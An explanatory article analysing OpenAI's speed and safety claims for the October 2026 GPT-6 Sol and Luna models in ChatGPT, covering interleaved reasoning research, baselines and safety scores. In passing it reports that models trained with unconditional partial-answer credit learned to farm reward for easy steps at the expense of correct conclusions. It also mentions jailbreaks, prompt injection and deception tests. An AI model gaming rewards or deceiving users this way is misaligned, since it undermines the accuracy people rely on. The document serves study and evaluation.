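# OpenAI's speed and safety claims for GPT-6 in ChatGPT

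## What OpenAI released and what it claimed

ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, runs on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write replies one small piece at a time. OpenAI changes these models often, and on 7 October 2026 it began rolling out two new ones, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the Chat tab, where people hold ordinary conversations. OpenAI said that the new models answer sooner than the GPT-5.6 models they replaced and are safer. Those two aims can conflict. Reasoning before a reply gives a model a chance to notice that a request is dangerous, so a design that puts words on the screen earlier might weaken that check, and only tests can show whether it did.

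### The launch

On 7 October OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Sol to the individual plans Plus and Pro and the organisational plans Business and Enterprise. Users of the Free plan and of Go, a low-priced subscription, got GPT-6 Luna from 8 October. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面* (2026), described the same division but dated the announcement 8 October, which it already was in Beijing. It added that the rollout to paid plans would be gradual and that business users' access would depend on their administrators' settings. Someone who commented on ChatGPT's speed on 8 October may therefore still have had the old model.

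OpenAI said that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so a fault that affected one user in a million each week would affect more than 1,200 people. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, described Sol as OpenAI's flagship and Luna as its fastest and most cost-efficient model, and the company kept both names for GPT-6. Most users pay nothing, so most got Luna. Press coverage, such as Moon's (2026) *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* in Engadget, tended to treat GPT-6 as a single model. But a good score for Sol is weak evidence about Luna, the smaller model that most people use, so readers have to check which model each of OpenAI's figures refers to.

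Codex (OpenAI's agent for programming) and ChatGPT Work (the part of ChatGPT for professional tasks) kept the models they already had.

### Reasoning, effort and interactive answers

A reasoning model first generates working text, most of which the user never sees, where it can break up the problem, try an approach and correct mistakes. It then draws on that text to write its reply. The extra text tends to improve answers to hard questions, but it takes time to produce. OpenAI made reasoning part of the standard ChatGPT experience in August 2025 with GPT-5. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) advertised "built-in thinking" and a system that would choose between a quick reply and longer thinking depending on the question. Users usually wait for the reasoning to finish before the answer begins. The October models (the versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna that OpenAI released in the Chat tab on 7 and 8 October)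 can begin the visible answer while they are still reasoning.

Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on a question before and during its answer. In ChatGPT it runs from Instant to Extra High. Plus and Pro subscribers got a slider for it in August 2026, and Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Improves GPT-5.6 Sol* described a "Think" button that lets users turn up the reasoning for a harder question. More effort generally produces a better answer but takes longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that, for the August release, the company ran its safety tests at the lowest settings, because the vast majority of use happens there, and its tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the models could do. A safety score at Instant may not hold at Extra High. The claimed speed gain from overlapping the reasoning with the answer is presumably small at low settings,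 where there is little reasoning to overlap. Most use still happens at those settings if people use ChatGPT as they did in August.

Intelligent UI (user interface) lets ChatGPT include charts, buttons, forms and small working tools in an answer alongside text. 凤凰网 gave the example of someone planning a group meal, who can change the number of guests and see the shopping quantities update. A student can change the inputs of a diagram and see the result. Users can also ask for a tool for a particular task, such as a bill splitter or a savings calculator, or for a small game to play in the conversation. ChatGPT can still reply in plain text when that suits the question. OpenAI built a component library and a compiler for the feature so that a chart or form can appear bit by bit as the model generates it. It also began assessing layout, visual presentation and interaction in training. The gradual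 display matters for the speed claim because a working calculator usually takes more output to produce than a short paragraph, and users would notice the delay if they had to wait for all of it.

### System cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards, published with the model. OpenAI's cards outline the training data and give scores on tests of harmful replies, resistance to manipulation, health advice and factual accuracy. They also rate each model under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for assessing dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs. In the July card, for example, OpenAI treated all the GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and described the corresponding safeguards.

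The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results, so a card is a detailed account from an interested party. The developer can also revise it. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log of its card for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly released by then, that it had corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, after finding a misconfiguration. Under the same date, the log lists updates to some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. Because the cards can change, their figures are safest to cite with a date.

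OpenAI published the card for the October models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on the day of the launch. Both this card and the August card include tests of difficult prompts, images, replies to users under 18, health advice and factual errors. Both also cover jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or tool result to redirect the model. The October card adds a separate page on jailbreaks that take place over several messages, a mental health benchmark and a chapter on alignment. That chapter includes tests of whether a model obeys restrictions, heeds warnings and avoids deceiving its users. One of these tests uses a broken search tool.

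OpenAI also replaced the August chapter on "Disallowed Content" with one on "Safe Completions", its term for replies that help as far as the safety rules allow, instead of refusing outright or complying fully.

### Three sets of models

OpenAI uses the names Sol and Luna for several different models. In August it told them apart by release month, and the same method works for the autumn releases.

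| Set | Models | Release | Where people used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| August models | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 August 2026 | Chat tab, until the October models replaced them |
| September models | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT Work, also after the October launch |
| October models | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 7 October (Sol) and 8 October 2026 (Luna) | Chat tab |

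The August models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, while Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions of GPT-5.6. One name therefore already covered separate chat and work versions before GPT-6.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presented the September models as cheaper, faster relatives of GPT-6 Astra, trained with similar methods, and focused mostly on professional work, coding and computer use. OpenAI documented their safety in an appendix to the Astra card. It tuned the October models for everyday conversation and gave them their own card.

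The choice of baseline, the older model against which OpenAI measures the new one, can therefore determine whether a result counts as an improvement. In an invented example, the August version of Sol gives an acceptable reply 80 times in 100 on a test of harmful requests, the September version 92 times and the October version 86 times. OpenAI could truthfully report that the October version improved on the August version, the model it had just replaced. A critic could also truthfully report a regression, a lower score than the previous model's on the same test, by comparing the October version with the September one, which had the same name and was two weeks older.

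For people who use only the Chat tab, the August models are the fair baseline, since they had those models the day before. But a gain over August cannot show that the faster design did no harm, because a great deal changed between August and October, including the model's generation, the way it answers and the form of its answers. The September models are a closer match for that purpose, but OpenAI built them for other work, so a difference might come from the tuning for conversation in general rather than from starting the answer earlier.

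OpenAI's past reporting gives some reason to watch for this. In the August card, the tables on harmful content, image prompts and simulated mental-health conversations compare the new models with versions of the earlier chat models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, but not with the July versions of GPT-5.6. That choice is defensible in a report on a chat product, but readers couldn't tell from those tables whether the chat version was safer or less safe than the Codex model of the same name.

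A reader also can't safely fill such a gap with a number from another card. OpenAI warned in August that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. A sound comparison requires testing both models on the same version of the test, preferably at the same reasoning effort.

### The claims

OpenAI made its speed and safety claims about GPT-6 in an announcement, *GPT-6 for everyone*, and in the system card published the same day. It generally compared GPT-6 with GPT-5.6.

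| Claim about the October models | Baseline | Where OpenAI made it |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | | |
| They begin to answer while still reasoning | None needed: a description of the design | Announcement |
| Answers that need a web search start sooner | GPT-5.6 | Announcement |
| **Safety** | | |
| They resist attempts to bypass their safety training more strongly | GPT-5.6 | Announcement |
| They protect better against cyber, biological and violent misuse | GPT-5.6 | Launch material of 7 October |
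| They make better use of the conversation's history to spot risk | GPT-5.6 | Launch material of 7 October |
| They refuse fewer requests needlessly | GPT-5.6 | Launch material of 7 October |
| They are more honest about their own limits | GPT-5.6 | Announcement |

OpenAI's speed claim is narrower in more detailed accounts. A one-line summary on OpenAI's Swedish-language site promises faster answers without qualification and does not mention safety. Kanchwala (2026) likewise reported a claim of "faster responses and stronger safety" in *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*, a news report for India's Free Press Journal. According to the fuller account by 凤凰网, OpenAI based the claim on an internal evaluation, and the improvement applies to some everyday tasks and to questions that need a web search. The claim that answers start sooner refers to the time to first answer, which is the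 wait between sending a question and seeing the first useful part of the reply. A reply that starts sooner can still finish at the same time or later.

The safety claims cover different things, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Resistance to bypass attempts concerns people who use tricks, such as a false pretext or a slow build-up over many messages. Protection against misuse also has to cover people who ask outright for help with an attack. The claim about conversation history concerns requests that look harmless on their own. For example, a question about the dose of a common painkiller is usually routine but is alarming if the user wrote about suicide ten messages earlier, and a model that evaluates only the latest message will miss the risk.

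The claim about refusals concerns the opposite failure from the other safety claims. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful replies, but it would be useless. A higher safety score therefore means more when a second measurement shows that the model still helps people with legitimate questions, including uncomfortable ones about medicines, weapons law or computer security. If OpenAI is right on both counts, the October models have become better at telling dangerous requests from innocent ones, but if only the safety scores rose, the models may just have become more cautious.

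As 凤凰网 words the claim, the models have improved at recognising and explaining the limits of their abilities. This covers a model reporting that it cannot open a file, or that its search failed, rather than making up a result. The claim is narrower than one of factual accuracy, because a model can correctly report a broken tool and still get a date wrong.

"Better protection" might refer to the models themselves or to the further safeguards around them in ChatGPT, which include classifiers, separate models that check a request or reply and can block it. In August OpenAI tested the models for harmful replies and jailbreaks without the full set of these safeguards, to measure how the models themselves behave. Such a test can overstate the danger ChatGPT poses to the public, since a classifier might have stopped the bad reply. It can also miss an improvement that came entirely from a better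 classifier, so it can confirm the claim only if the model itself improved.

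## How GPT-6 begins to answer before it has finished reasoning

A language model produces its hidden reasoning and its visible answer the same way, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. This process doesn't require the model to finish reasoning before it answers. Developers trained reasoning models to work in that order, and they can train them to use a different one. In interleaved reasoning, for example, the model alternates between hidden reasoning and visible answer text.

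### The old sequence and the new one

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether the local science museum is open this Sunday and what tickets would cost for two adults and two children. A model that reasons to the end first might go through these steps:

1. It works out that it needs the opening hours, the ticket prices and any notices of closures.
2. It searches the web for the hours.
3. It searches for the prices and adds them up.
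4. It looks for closures.
5. It writes the whole answer.

The user sees no part of the answer before step 5. Chatbots have long displayed their answers word by word, but that only helps once the model has started writing. With interleaved reasoning, the same question might go like this:

1. The model works out what it needs and searches for the hours.
2. It writes that the museum normally opens from 10 to 5 on Sundays.
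3. It searches for the prices while the user reads.
4. It adds the total cost to the answer.
5. It looks for closures, finds that the planetarium is shut for repairs, and adds that too.

ChatGPT does about the same amount of work, but the first useful sentence arrives after one search instead of three. In *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨亮 (2026) reports that ChatGPT can also start answering while it is still using tools, then add further findings without the user asking again. OpenAI put the average time saved at 44% for web-search questions at the Instant setting.

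*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that delays above four seconds made conversations with virtual characters significantly worse for users. People probably tolerate longer delays in a typed chat.

### What OpenAI has said about the training

According to its announcement, OpenAI trained the October models to take waiting time into account, to make each part of a reply useful without filler, and to keep the whole reply coherent and factual. These aims conflict. A model rewarded only for a short wait would soon learn to open every reply with a polite sentence about looking into the matter, while one rewarded only for accuracy would have little incentive to start answering before it had finished reasoning.

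OpenAI has not published the reward it used, so outsiders do not know how much extra risk of error it accepted for a shorter wait. It also has not published how often the models stop to answer.

The public description would also fit a design in which a model reasons and writes at the same time instead of alternating between the two. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tested such a design, with parallel streams for reading, reasoning and answering that can draw on one another. The design removed the delay before the first token on most tasks and largely preserved accuracy.

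### Rewarding correct partial answers

Researchers elsewhere have published their methods in detail, though for models that are probably far smaller than GPT-6. In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Xie, Qiu and colleagues from Apple and Duke University trained two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They instructed the models to reason inside one pair of tags and to share partial answers inside another as soon as they became confident of them. The models learned the format quickly but needed more training to produce good partial answers.

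For that the team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score had three terms:

*reward = format + final answer + partial answers*

The first term checks that the model used the tags properly, and the second checks that its final answer is correct. The third gives credit for correct partial answers, but only if the final answer is also correct, the format is valid, and the model's accuracy on the current batch of problems is not much lower than on the previous batch.

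One set of training problems was logic puzzles about who tells the truth and who lies. A model might state early that Anna is a liar, and a few steps later that Ben is truthful. If it then solves the whole puzzle, it gets extra reward for both statements, and the best-performing version of the reward gives more for the earlier one. If it gets the puzzle wrong, it gets no extra reward for either statement.

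The conditions turned out to be necessary. When the team gave the smaller model credit for partial answers unconditionally, its average accuracy was 39.2%, against 41.6% with no such credit at all. A model can apparently learn to collect points for easy steps at the expense of the conclusion. With the conditions in place, accuracy rose:

| Model | Training | Correct final answers | Share of the output before the first answer text |
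|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Reason first | 42.0% | 87.5% |
| 1.5 billion | Interleaved | 41.6% | 17.2% |
| 1.5 billion | Interleaved, with credit for partial answers | 50.1% | 16.9% |
| 7 billion | Reason first | 70.3% | 90.3% |
| 7 billion | Interleaved | 70.4% | 16.8% |
| 7 billion | Interleaved, with credit for partial answers | 74.3% | 16.1% |

These figures are averages over five sets of problems. Interleaving alone barely changed accuracy. The improvement came with the extra credit and was uneven across the sets. The smaller model gained 19 percentage points on the logic puzzles but lost one on MATH, a set of mathematics problems it had not trained on.

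Xie and colleagues summarise the last column as showing that the first answer arrives more than 80% sooner. They measured how far into the whole output the first answer text appears, not how many seconds it takes, so their figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 44%. For each method, they also reported the version of the model with the best test score, which somewhat inflates all the accuracy figures.

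A larger obstacle to applying the method to ChatGPT is that the method needs an answer key for every step, which the training puzzles had but a question about a museum visit doesn't. OpenAI presumably had to judge the parts of such answers another way, perhaps by using another model as the grader.

### Learning when to speak

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Think, When to Speak*, placed each part of an answer only where the reasoning so far supported it, a stricter condition than the model's own confidence. They started with about 330,000 problems, each with written-out reasoning and a finished answer, and split both texts into blocks. After each block of reasoning, a checker determined how much of the answer the reasoning so far supported, and they inserted any newly supported part at that point. In the museum example, this rule would allow the sentence about normal Sunday hours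 after the first search, but hold back "yes, it is open this Sunday" until the model had checked for closures.

The team first trained models to imitate these rearranged examples and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers only. The results on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, show what each stage did to two Qwen3 models:

| Model | Training | Correct | Average stretch of hidden reasoning (tokens) |
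|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | Reason first | 80.6% | 16,709 |
| 30 billion | Interleaved, after imitation | 50.8% | 3,522 |
| 30 billion | Interleaved, after reinforcement learning | 79.2% | 13,829 |
| 4 billion | Reason first | 73.8% | 21,316 |
| 4 billion | Interleaved, after imitation | 38.3% | 4,035 |
| 4 billion | Interleaved, after reinforcement learning | 80.0% | 8,519 |

After the imitation stage, both models produced visible text often, but they were wrong far more than before. Reinforcement learning restored their accuracy but also lengthened the stretches of hidden reasoning. In the larger model, these stretches ended up only 17% shorter than in the model that reasoned first, and accuracy was slightly lower. The smaller model did better on both measures, although its interleaved version had 120 additional training steps, which may explain part of its lead.

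When rewarded only for correctness, the smaller model also came to produce answer text less often. Its average number of reasoning blocks fell from 6.0 to 3.7 over the first 400 steps. Adding an incentive for shorter blocks raised the average to 7.5, but accuracy improved more slowly. A developer can therefore use the reward to set how often a model produces answer text. OpenAI has not disclosed the reward it used, which matters because two models that both "answer while reasoning" may differ greatly in how much reasoning they do before their first sentence.

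The training, which focused on mathematics, lowered the models' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but interleaving limited the damage. The two original models scored 64.0% and 55.9%. After training, the interleaved versions scored 57.1% and 49.3%, while the versions that reasoned first scored 51.4% and 19.0%. Because the interleaved versions also got worse, the 30-point gap for the second model is weaker support for interleaving than it appears.

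Other researchers have adapted the idea to particular needs. *Thinking-while-speaking* (2026) applied interleaving to speech, where a long silence is especially awkward. On mathematics problems, a version trained to keep each stretch of reasoning near a target length used the least reasoning in total, while another interleaved version was slightly more accurate but reasoned for significantly longer. In *PLANTAIN* (2025), the first visible part is a step-by-step plan, which the user can correct before the model reasons from a false premise. Accuracy on mathematics and coding problems improved by about 6%, and the first response came over 60% sooner. However, most people want more than a plan from a first answer, and someone who asks about Sunday opening hours gains little from reading that the model will look them up.

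### The risk of speaking too soon

The main objection to the design is that a model that starts answering early may commit to a mistake. Suppose ChatGPT writes that a museum is open on Sunday, then finds a notice that it is closed that day for a private event. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the false sentence may bias the rest of the answer, for example by leading the model to discount the notice. Otherwise, the model has to contradict what the reader has already seen. For this reason, Wei and colleagues treat visible text as irreversible and intend later reasoning to extend earlier statements without contradicting them.

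There is evidence that models often settle on an answer late. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) interrupted models' reasoning on arithmetic problems at each tenth of its length and asked for an immediate answer. The models could often answer correctly at the start, but their accuracy then fell, and in most cases they did not settle on the correct answer until near the end. A model that answered halfway through could therefore get a problem wrong that it would later have solved. However, the experiment forced the models to answer at fixed points, while an interleaved model can learn to wait until it has something reliable to report.

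*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tested the timing more directly in diffusion language models, which can fill in words out of order. Such a model can finalize its answer before it has finished the reasoning that appears above it. The researchers reserved a place for the answer, then compared delaying the answer with delaying part of the reasoning by the same amount. Delaying the answer gave higher accuracy on all three models they tested. But reserving the place had encouraged the models to answer early, so the benefit may not extend to other formats.

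More reasoning before the answer doesn't always help. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined multiple-choice errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. In 33.8% of them, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead, so the remaining reasoning delayed the answer without correcting it.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) found an extreme case using a trick question about whether to walk or drive, to which the right answer is to drive. One open-weight model chose walking in 194 of 210 runs. Extended thinking barely helped, with error rates between 85% and 100%. A reply format with an early slot for the action produced the wrong answer every time, which fits the objection. But the plain question also produced the wrong answer in 85% of sampled runs, a difference of only three runs out of the 20 sampled per condition.

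The best evidence against the objection comes from another experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which the smaller model listed its partial answers only after it had finished reasoning, just before the final answer. With credit for partial answers in both cases, this delayed version averaged 33.1% on four sets of problems, while the interleaved version averaged 44.9%. Stating a correct result along the way may help the model get the next step right. But the delayed version also did slightly worse than the ordinary model that reasoned first, which averaged about 36% on the same problems, so part of the gap may come from an awkward format.

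Early statements therefore seem to help when they are correct and the next step builds on them, as in a logic puzzle. They are riskier when a late discovery can overturn the conclusion, as is often the case with questions that need a web search. *Mitigating Response Delays* raises a similar problem in conversation, where important information at the end of a user's turn can force a system to restructure a reply it has already begun.

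Accuracy scores also leave out part of the harm. Both Xie and Wei measured whether a model's final answer was right, so a reply can open with an error, correct it later and still pass. Someone who reads only the first sentence before leaving for the museum misses the correction. Wei and colleagues left the analysis of unsupported early statements to future work. Even a statement that passes their check can mislead someone who stops reading there. For example, "normally open from 10 to 5 on Sundays" is still true when the museum is closed for an event.

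These experiments tested mathematics, science, logic and similar tasks, not dangerous requests, where an early mistake could do more damage. A model can correct a wrong opening time later in its reply, but if it gives a usable step towards making a weapon before it has reasoned far enough to detect the danger, the user already has that step. A classifier might still block the text before it reaches the screen, but it would have less of the reply to assess.

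## OpenAI's speed measurements

OpenAI based its speed claim on two results from internal tests, reported in the announcement *GPT-6 for everyone*. In the first, GPT-6 at the Instant setting started answering questions that need a web search 44% sooner on average than GPT-5.6 at Instant. In the second, GPT-6 at Extra High began answering as quickly as GPT-5.6 at Medium. It also scored higher than GPT-5.6 at Extra High on everyday agentic tasks, in which the model takes several steps on the user's behalf, such as searching, comparing offers and drawing up a plan.

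Both timings measure when an answer begins. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe the benefit the same way: "You can start reading before the full answer is ready." OpenAI has not shown that the full answer is ready any sooner.

### Start, output and finish

How fast a chatbot feels depends partly on the time to first answer and partly on the speed of output, which is the number of tokens the model writes per second once it has started. If the model finishes its reasoning first, these two figures and the length of the answer determine when the user has the whole reply:

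*finish = time to first answer + (length ÷ speed of output)*

A model that answers while it reasons also has to stop along the way to think or search, so its formula has an extra term:

*finish = time to first answer + (length ÷ speed of output) + pauses*

In an invented example, GPT-5.6 reasons and searches for 5.0 seconds, then writes for 7 seconds, finishing at 12 seconds. GPT-6 does the same work but starts writing after 2.8 seconds, which is 44% sooner. It does the other 2.2 seconds of reasoning and searching in pauses between parts of the answer, so it also finishes at 12 seconds.

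What the user gains depends on which part of the answer they need. Suppose the answer is 100 words long, the user reads four words a second, and the text always stays ahead of them:

| What the user wants | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first words | 5.0 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 44% |
| To read the whole answer | 30.0 seconds | 27.8 seconds | 7% |
| The complete answer, to copy into an email | 12.0 seconds | 12.0 seconds | None |

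OpenAI has published the other kinds of speed figures for other products. It gave an output speed of up to 750 tokens per second for Ultrafast, a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on hardware from the chip company Cerebras. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per finished task in a simulation using the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a 47% saving, close to the figure for web searches, but here readers can also see that it amounts to 35 minutes.

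The length of the answer can matter more than any of this. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), which introduced the August models, shows two replies to someone who wanted to cycle to a San Francisco beach without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant wrote about 175 words, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 70 and added a weather display. At the same output speed, the second reply's text would take 60% less time to write. The October models therefore replaced models that OpenAI had already tuned to be brief. Interactive elements add to the output, so an answer with a working bill splitter could easily start sooner than the old plain-text answer but finish later.

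A tester also has to decide what counts as the start of an answer. In mid-October OpenAI gave ChatGPT's voice mode a wider range of short phrases for telling users that it is searching. These phrases are useful in conversation, where silence can sound like a dropped call, but a test that counted them as answers would make almost any model look quick. The fairest test would measure the time to the first sentence that helps with the question.

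### What an average of 44% can mean

A 44% cut would save less than half a second on a one-second wait, which the user may not notice, and almost nine seconds on a 20-second wait. A drop from 5.0 to 2.8 seconds would bring the wait below the four-second threshold from the experiment with virtual characters, but a drop from 10 to 5.6 would not. OpenAI did not publish the October waits in seconds, and its August post gave no waiting times for the older models, so readers cannot tell which of these examples is closest to the actual waits.

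"On average" is ambiguous too. If the wait falls from 2 seconds to 1 for one question and from 10 seconds to 8 for another, the reductions are 50% and 20%, which average 35%. But the total wait falls from 12 seconds to 9, a reduction of 25%. Both calculations are legitimate. Averaging the percentages gives every question equal weight, while adding up the seconds gives more weight to slow questions.

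An average can also hide questions that got slower. If the wait for the first words falls by 80% on two questions and rises by 28% on a third, the percentages still average to a 44% improvement. Nothing suggests that this happened in OpenAI's test, but a reader would need to see the spread of the results to rule it out.

The choice of questions matters at least as much as the arithmetic. When a question takes three searches, the model can postpone much of the work by reporting the first finding while it looks for the others. It can postpone much less when a question takes only one search, because it has nothing to report until that search is done. A test set with many complicated questions would therefore produce a larger gain than one with many simple ones. OpenAI has not published how many questions it used or how it chose them.

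OpenAI also has not given a figure for questions that need no search. The gain for these questions is probably smaller at Instant, where the model does little reasoning that it could postpone. If a third of messages needed a search and replies to the rest started no sooner than before, the average improvement across all messages, counting each equally, would be about 15%. The real share of searches may be quite different, but 44% is not a fair estimate for ChatGPT as a whole.

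The figure may also include improvements unrelated to answering early. In a post on the efficiency of GPT-5.6, OpenAI said its engineers continually measure how the system behaves in use, find the largest gaps and make changes, partly to shorten delays. Faster servers or a quicker search tool would shorten the wait even if the model finished reasoning before answering. To isolate the effect of the new design, OpenAI would have to time the same model with early answering switched on and off.

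The source of the 44% saving matters for safety, even if it makes little difference to users. If most of it came from better servers, the model might be losing very little reasoning time before its first sentence. If it all came from postponed reasoning, the model is more likely to start a reply before detecting a danger, and the safety tests have to rule out that greater risk.

### Extra High compared with Medium

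For the second result, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 at Medium as the baseline for how soon the answer starts and GPT-5.6 at Extra High as the baseline for the score. For Plus and Pro subscribers, both were the same model, because OpenAI had used a single version of GPT-5.6 Sol for quick replies and deeper reasoning since August. It said then that a higher setting should feel like the model taking extra time, not like switching to a different model. The October result means that part of this extra time no longer comes before the first words. Someone who used to choose Medium to avoid a long wait could now choose Extra High and start reading just as soon.

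They might still wait much longer for the finished result, which is usually what they want from an agentic task. In OpenAI's Codex example, a single turn includes inspecting source code, searching the release history, reading incident reports, editing a file and running tests. Each step can require a separate request to the model. Everyday tasks are simpler but have the same structure. A person who asks for a weekend itinerary may get a sensible opening sentence after the first search, but they can't book anything until ChatGPT has checked the trains and hotels.

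OpenAI can also change how much reasoning Medium and Extra High stand for when it releases a new model, so GPT-6 at Extra High might start answering early because it postpones some of its reasoning or because it reasons less. Either way, the higher score is fairly good evidence that the finished work did not suffer on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about the early parts of the answer, which OpenAI may not have graded.

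Even together, the two results don't show how long GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 each take to complete the same task at Extra High, the comparison heavy users would probably find most useful.

### Luna and token use

OpenAI did not publish separate speed figures for Luna, the model that Free and Go users have. In August, it had reported separate accuracy results for Sol and Luna from the same test. It is hard to guess whether Luna's speed figures would be better or worse. Luna is the smaller model and probably reasons faster, so web searches may account for more of its total wait. Postponing some of them could then save a larger share of the time. But a smaller model may need more attempts to find a useful page, which would delay the first reliable sentence.

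OpenAI also did not publish how many tokens the October models use per answer, including hidden reasoning. Two models that start answering at the same time and generate tokens at the same speed can finish at very different times if one uses more tokens. In a hypothetical case, both start after 3 seconds and generate 100 tokens per second. The model that needs another 500 tokens of reasoning and text finishes at 8 seconds, while the one that needs 2,000 finishes at 23 seconds.

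Answering early only changes the order of the tokens, so it does not in itself reduce their number. Training can change the number, however. The interleaved versions in *Thinking-while-speaking* differed significantly in how much they reasoned.

Token use also affects the cost of running ChatGPT. Developers who build on OpenAI's models pay by the token, so they would see an increase on their bills, but OpenAI bears the cost for Free plan users, to whom it gave unlimited text chats in August. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep reasoning short in the product that most people use. Less reasoning could improve the speed figures but worsen the answers, and without token counts, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a speed gain came from less reasoning or a better design.

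### Timings from outside OpenAI

No outside tester appears to have published timings of the October models in the Chat tab. Timings of GPT-6 Sol are easy to mistake for them. Independent testers usually measure speed through the programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own software to a model. The GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI introduced there is the September model, not the one in the Chat tab. An API test also leaves out much of what a ChatGPT user waits for, including the app itself and often the web search. It can roughly show how quickly this family of models writes, but it cannot confirm the 44%.

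Comments from users have a similar problem, because ChatGPT offers several models under the GPT-6 name. The Pro reasoning option in the Chat tab still used GPT-6 Astra after the October launch. On 16 October OpenAI announced "faster responses" for GPT-6 Pro, without giving a figure, and the ability to run several agents in parallel on parts of a task. A subscriber who wrote in late October that GPT-6 had become faster may have been describing that update. Astra itself can also run at different speeds. Since 29 September, subscribers to a $500-a-month plan have been able to use a faster mode in Work and Codex.

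A useful user report would therefore give the date, the plan and the effort setting. It would also include many timings, because waits vary with the question, the connection and the number of people using the service. If the waits for each model typically varied by about 3 seconds around their average, a tester would need roughly 30 timings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 5.0 to 2.8 seconds. One person's impression on the day of an update is very weak evidence, particularly when OpenAI has just told them to expect an improvement.

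An outsider could run a simple test by sending the same set of questions many times, recording the screen, and noting when the first useful sentence and the last word appear. That would give the absolute waits and finishing times that OpenAI left out, for Luna as well as Sol. Checking the 44% figure would also require timings of GPT-5.6 in the Chat tab. The October models replaced it there, so an outsider would probably need recordings from before 7 October.

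## Tests with difficult prompts, for adults and for teenagers

OpenAI gave the old and new models the same difficult requests and counted how often each replied with something that OpenAI's rules forbid. This is a more direct check on whether answering sooner makes ChatGPT less careful, which speed figures can't show. The tests covered adults, users under 18 and requests that include images. The October models did worse than the August models in several categories, and their largest known drops were on the tests for teenagers.

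### How OpenAI scores a reply

The prompts come from real ChatGPT conversations. Recent models scored so well on OpenAI's older tests that it could no longer use them to compare models, so it built a harder set around cases that its existing models still handled badly. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI described tests of this kind as close to a "worst case". They are typically very long conversations in which past models have given bad replies, and the new model has to reply well even though those earlier replies look like its own.

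An invented case shows the procedure:

1. OpenAI takes a conversation in which a user coaxed an older model into ever more graphic descriptions of an injury.
2. The new model receives the whole conversation and writes the next reply.
3. A second language model, the grader, compares that reply with OpenAI's policy on gore.
4. The reply passes if it contains nothing that the policy forbids.

The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher means safer. If it is the share of replies that pass, subtracting it from 1 gives the failure rate, which is easier to interpret near the top of the scale. For example, Luna's score on sexual content for users under 18 fell by about 8%, from 0.984 in August to 0.904 in October, but its failures would have risen sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6% of the test prompts.

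Some of the test sets appear to be small. The August scores for extremism are consistent with a set of 53 prompts, of which Sol failed five, Luna four and the previous model three. On a set that size, the gap between Sol's score of 0.906 and the previous model's 0.943 is only two replies. OpenAI therefore also reports whether a difference is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would usually produce.

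The score does not measure how serious a failure is, so a reply that goes slightly too far counts the same as a dangerous one. It also does not measure usefulness. OpenAI has trained its models for safe completions since GPT-5, so someone who asks how a poison works might get an explanation of its effects on the body but no dose or method of delivery. A model that gave that reply would get the same score as one that refused to discuss poisons.

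A fair comparison with August also requires testing the October models at the lowest effort settings, which OpenAI used for its August safety tests. But those tests would not cover the Extra High setting, where a model may postpone much of its reasoning until after its first sentence and answering early could do the most damage.

### Results for adults

OpenAI reported lower October scores for Sol in one adult category and for Luna in three. The table sets these regressions beside the August scores and those of the last version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which the August models replaced:

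| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | Sol, August | Luna, August | Regression in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 | Sol and Luna |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 | Luna |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 | Luna |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 | Neither |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 | Neither |
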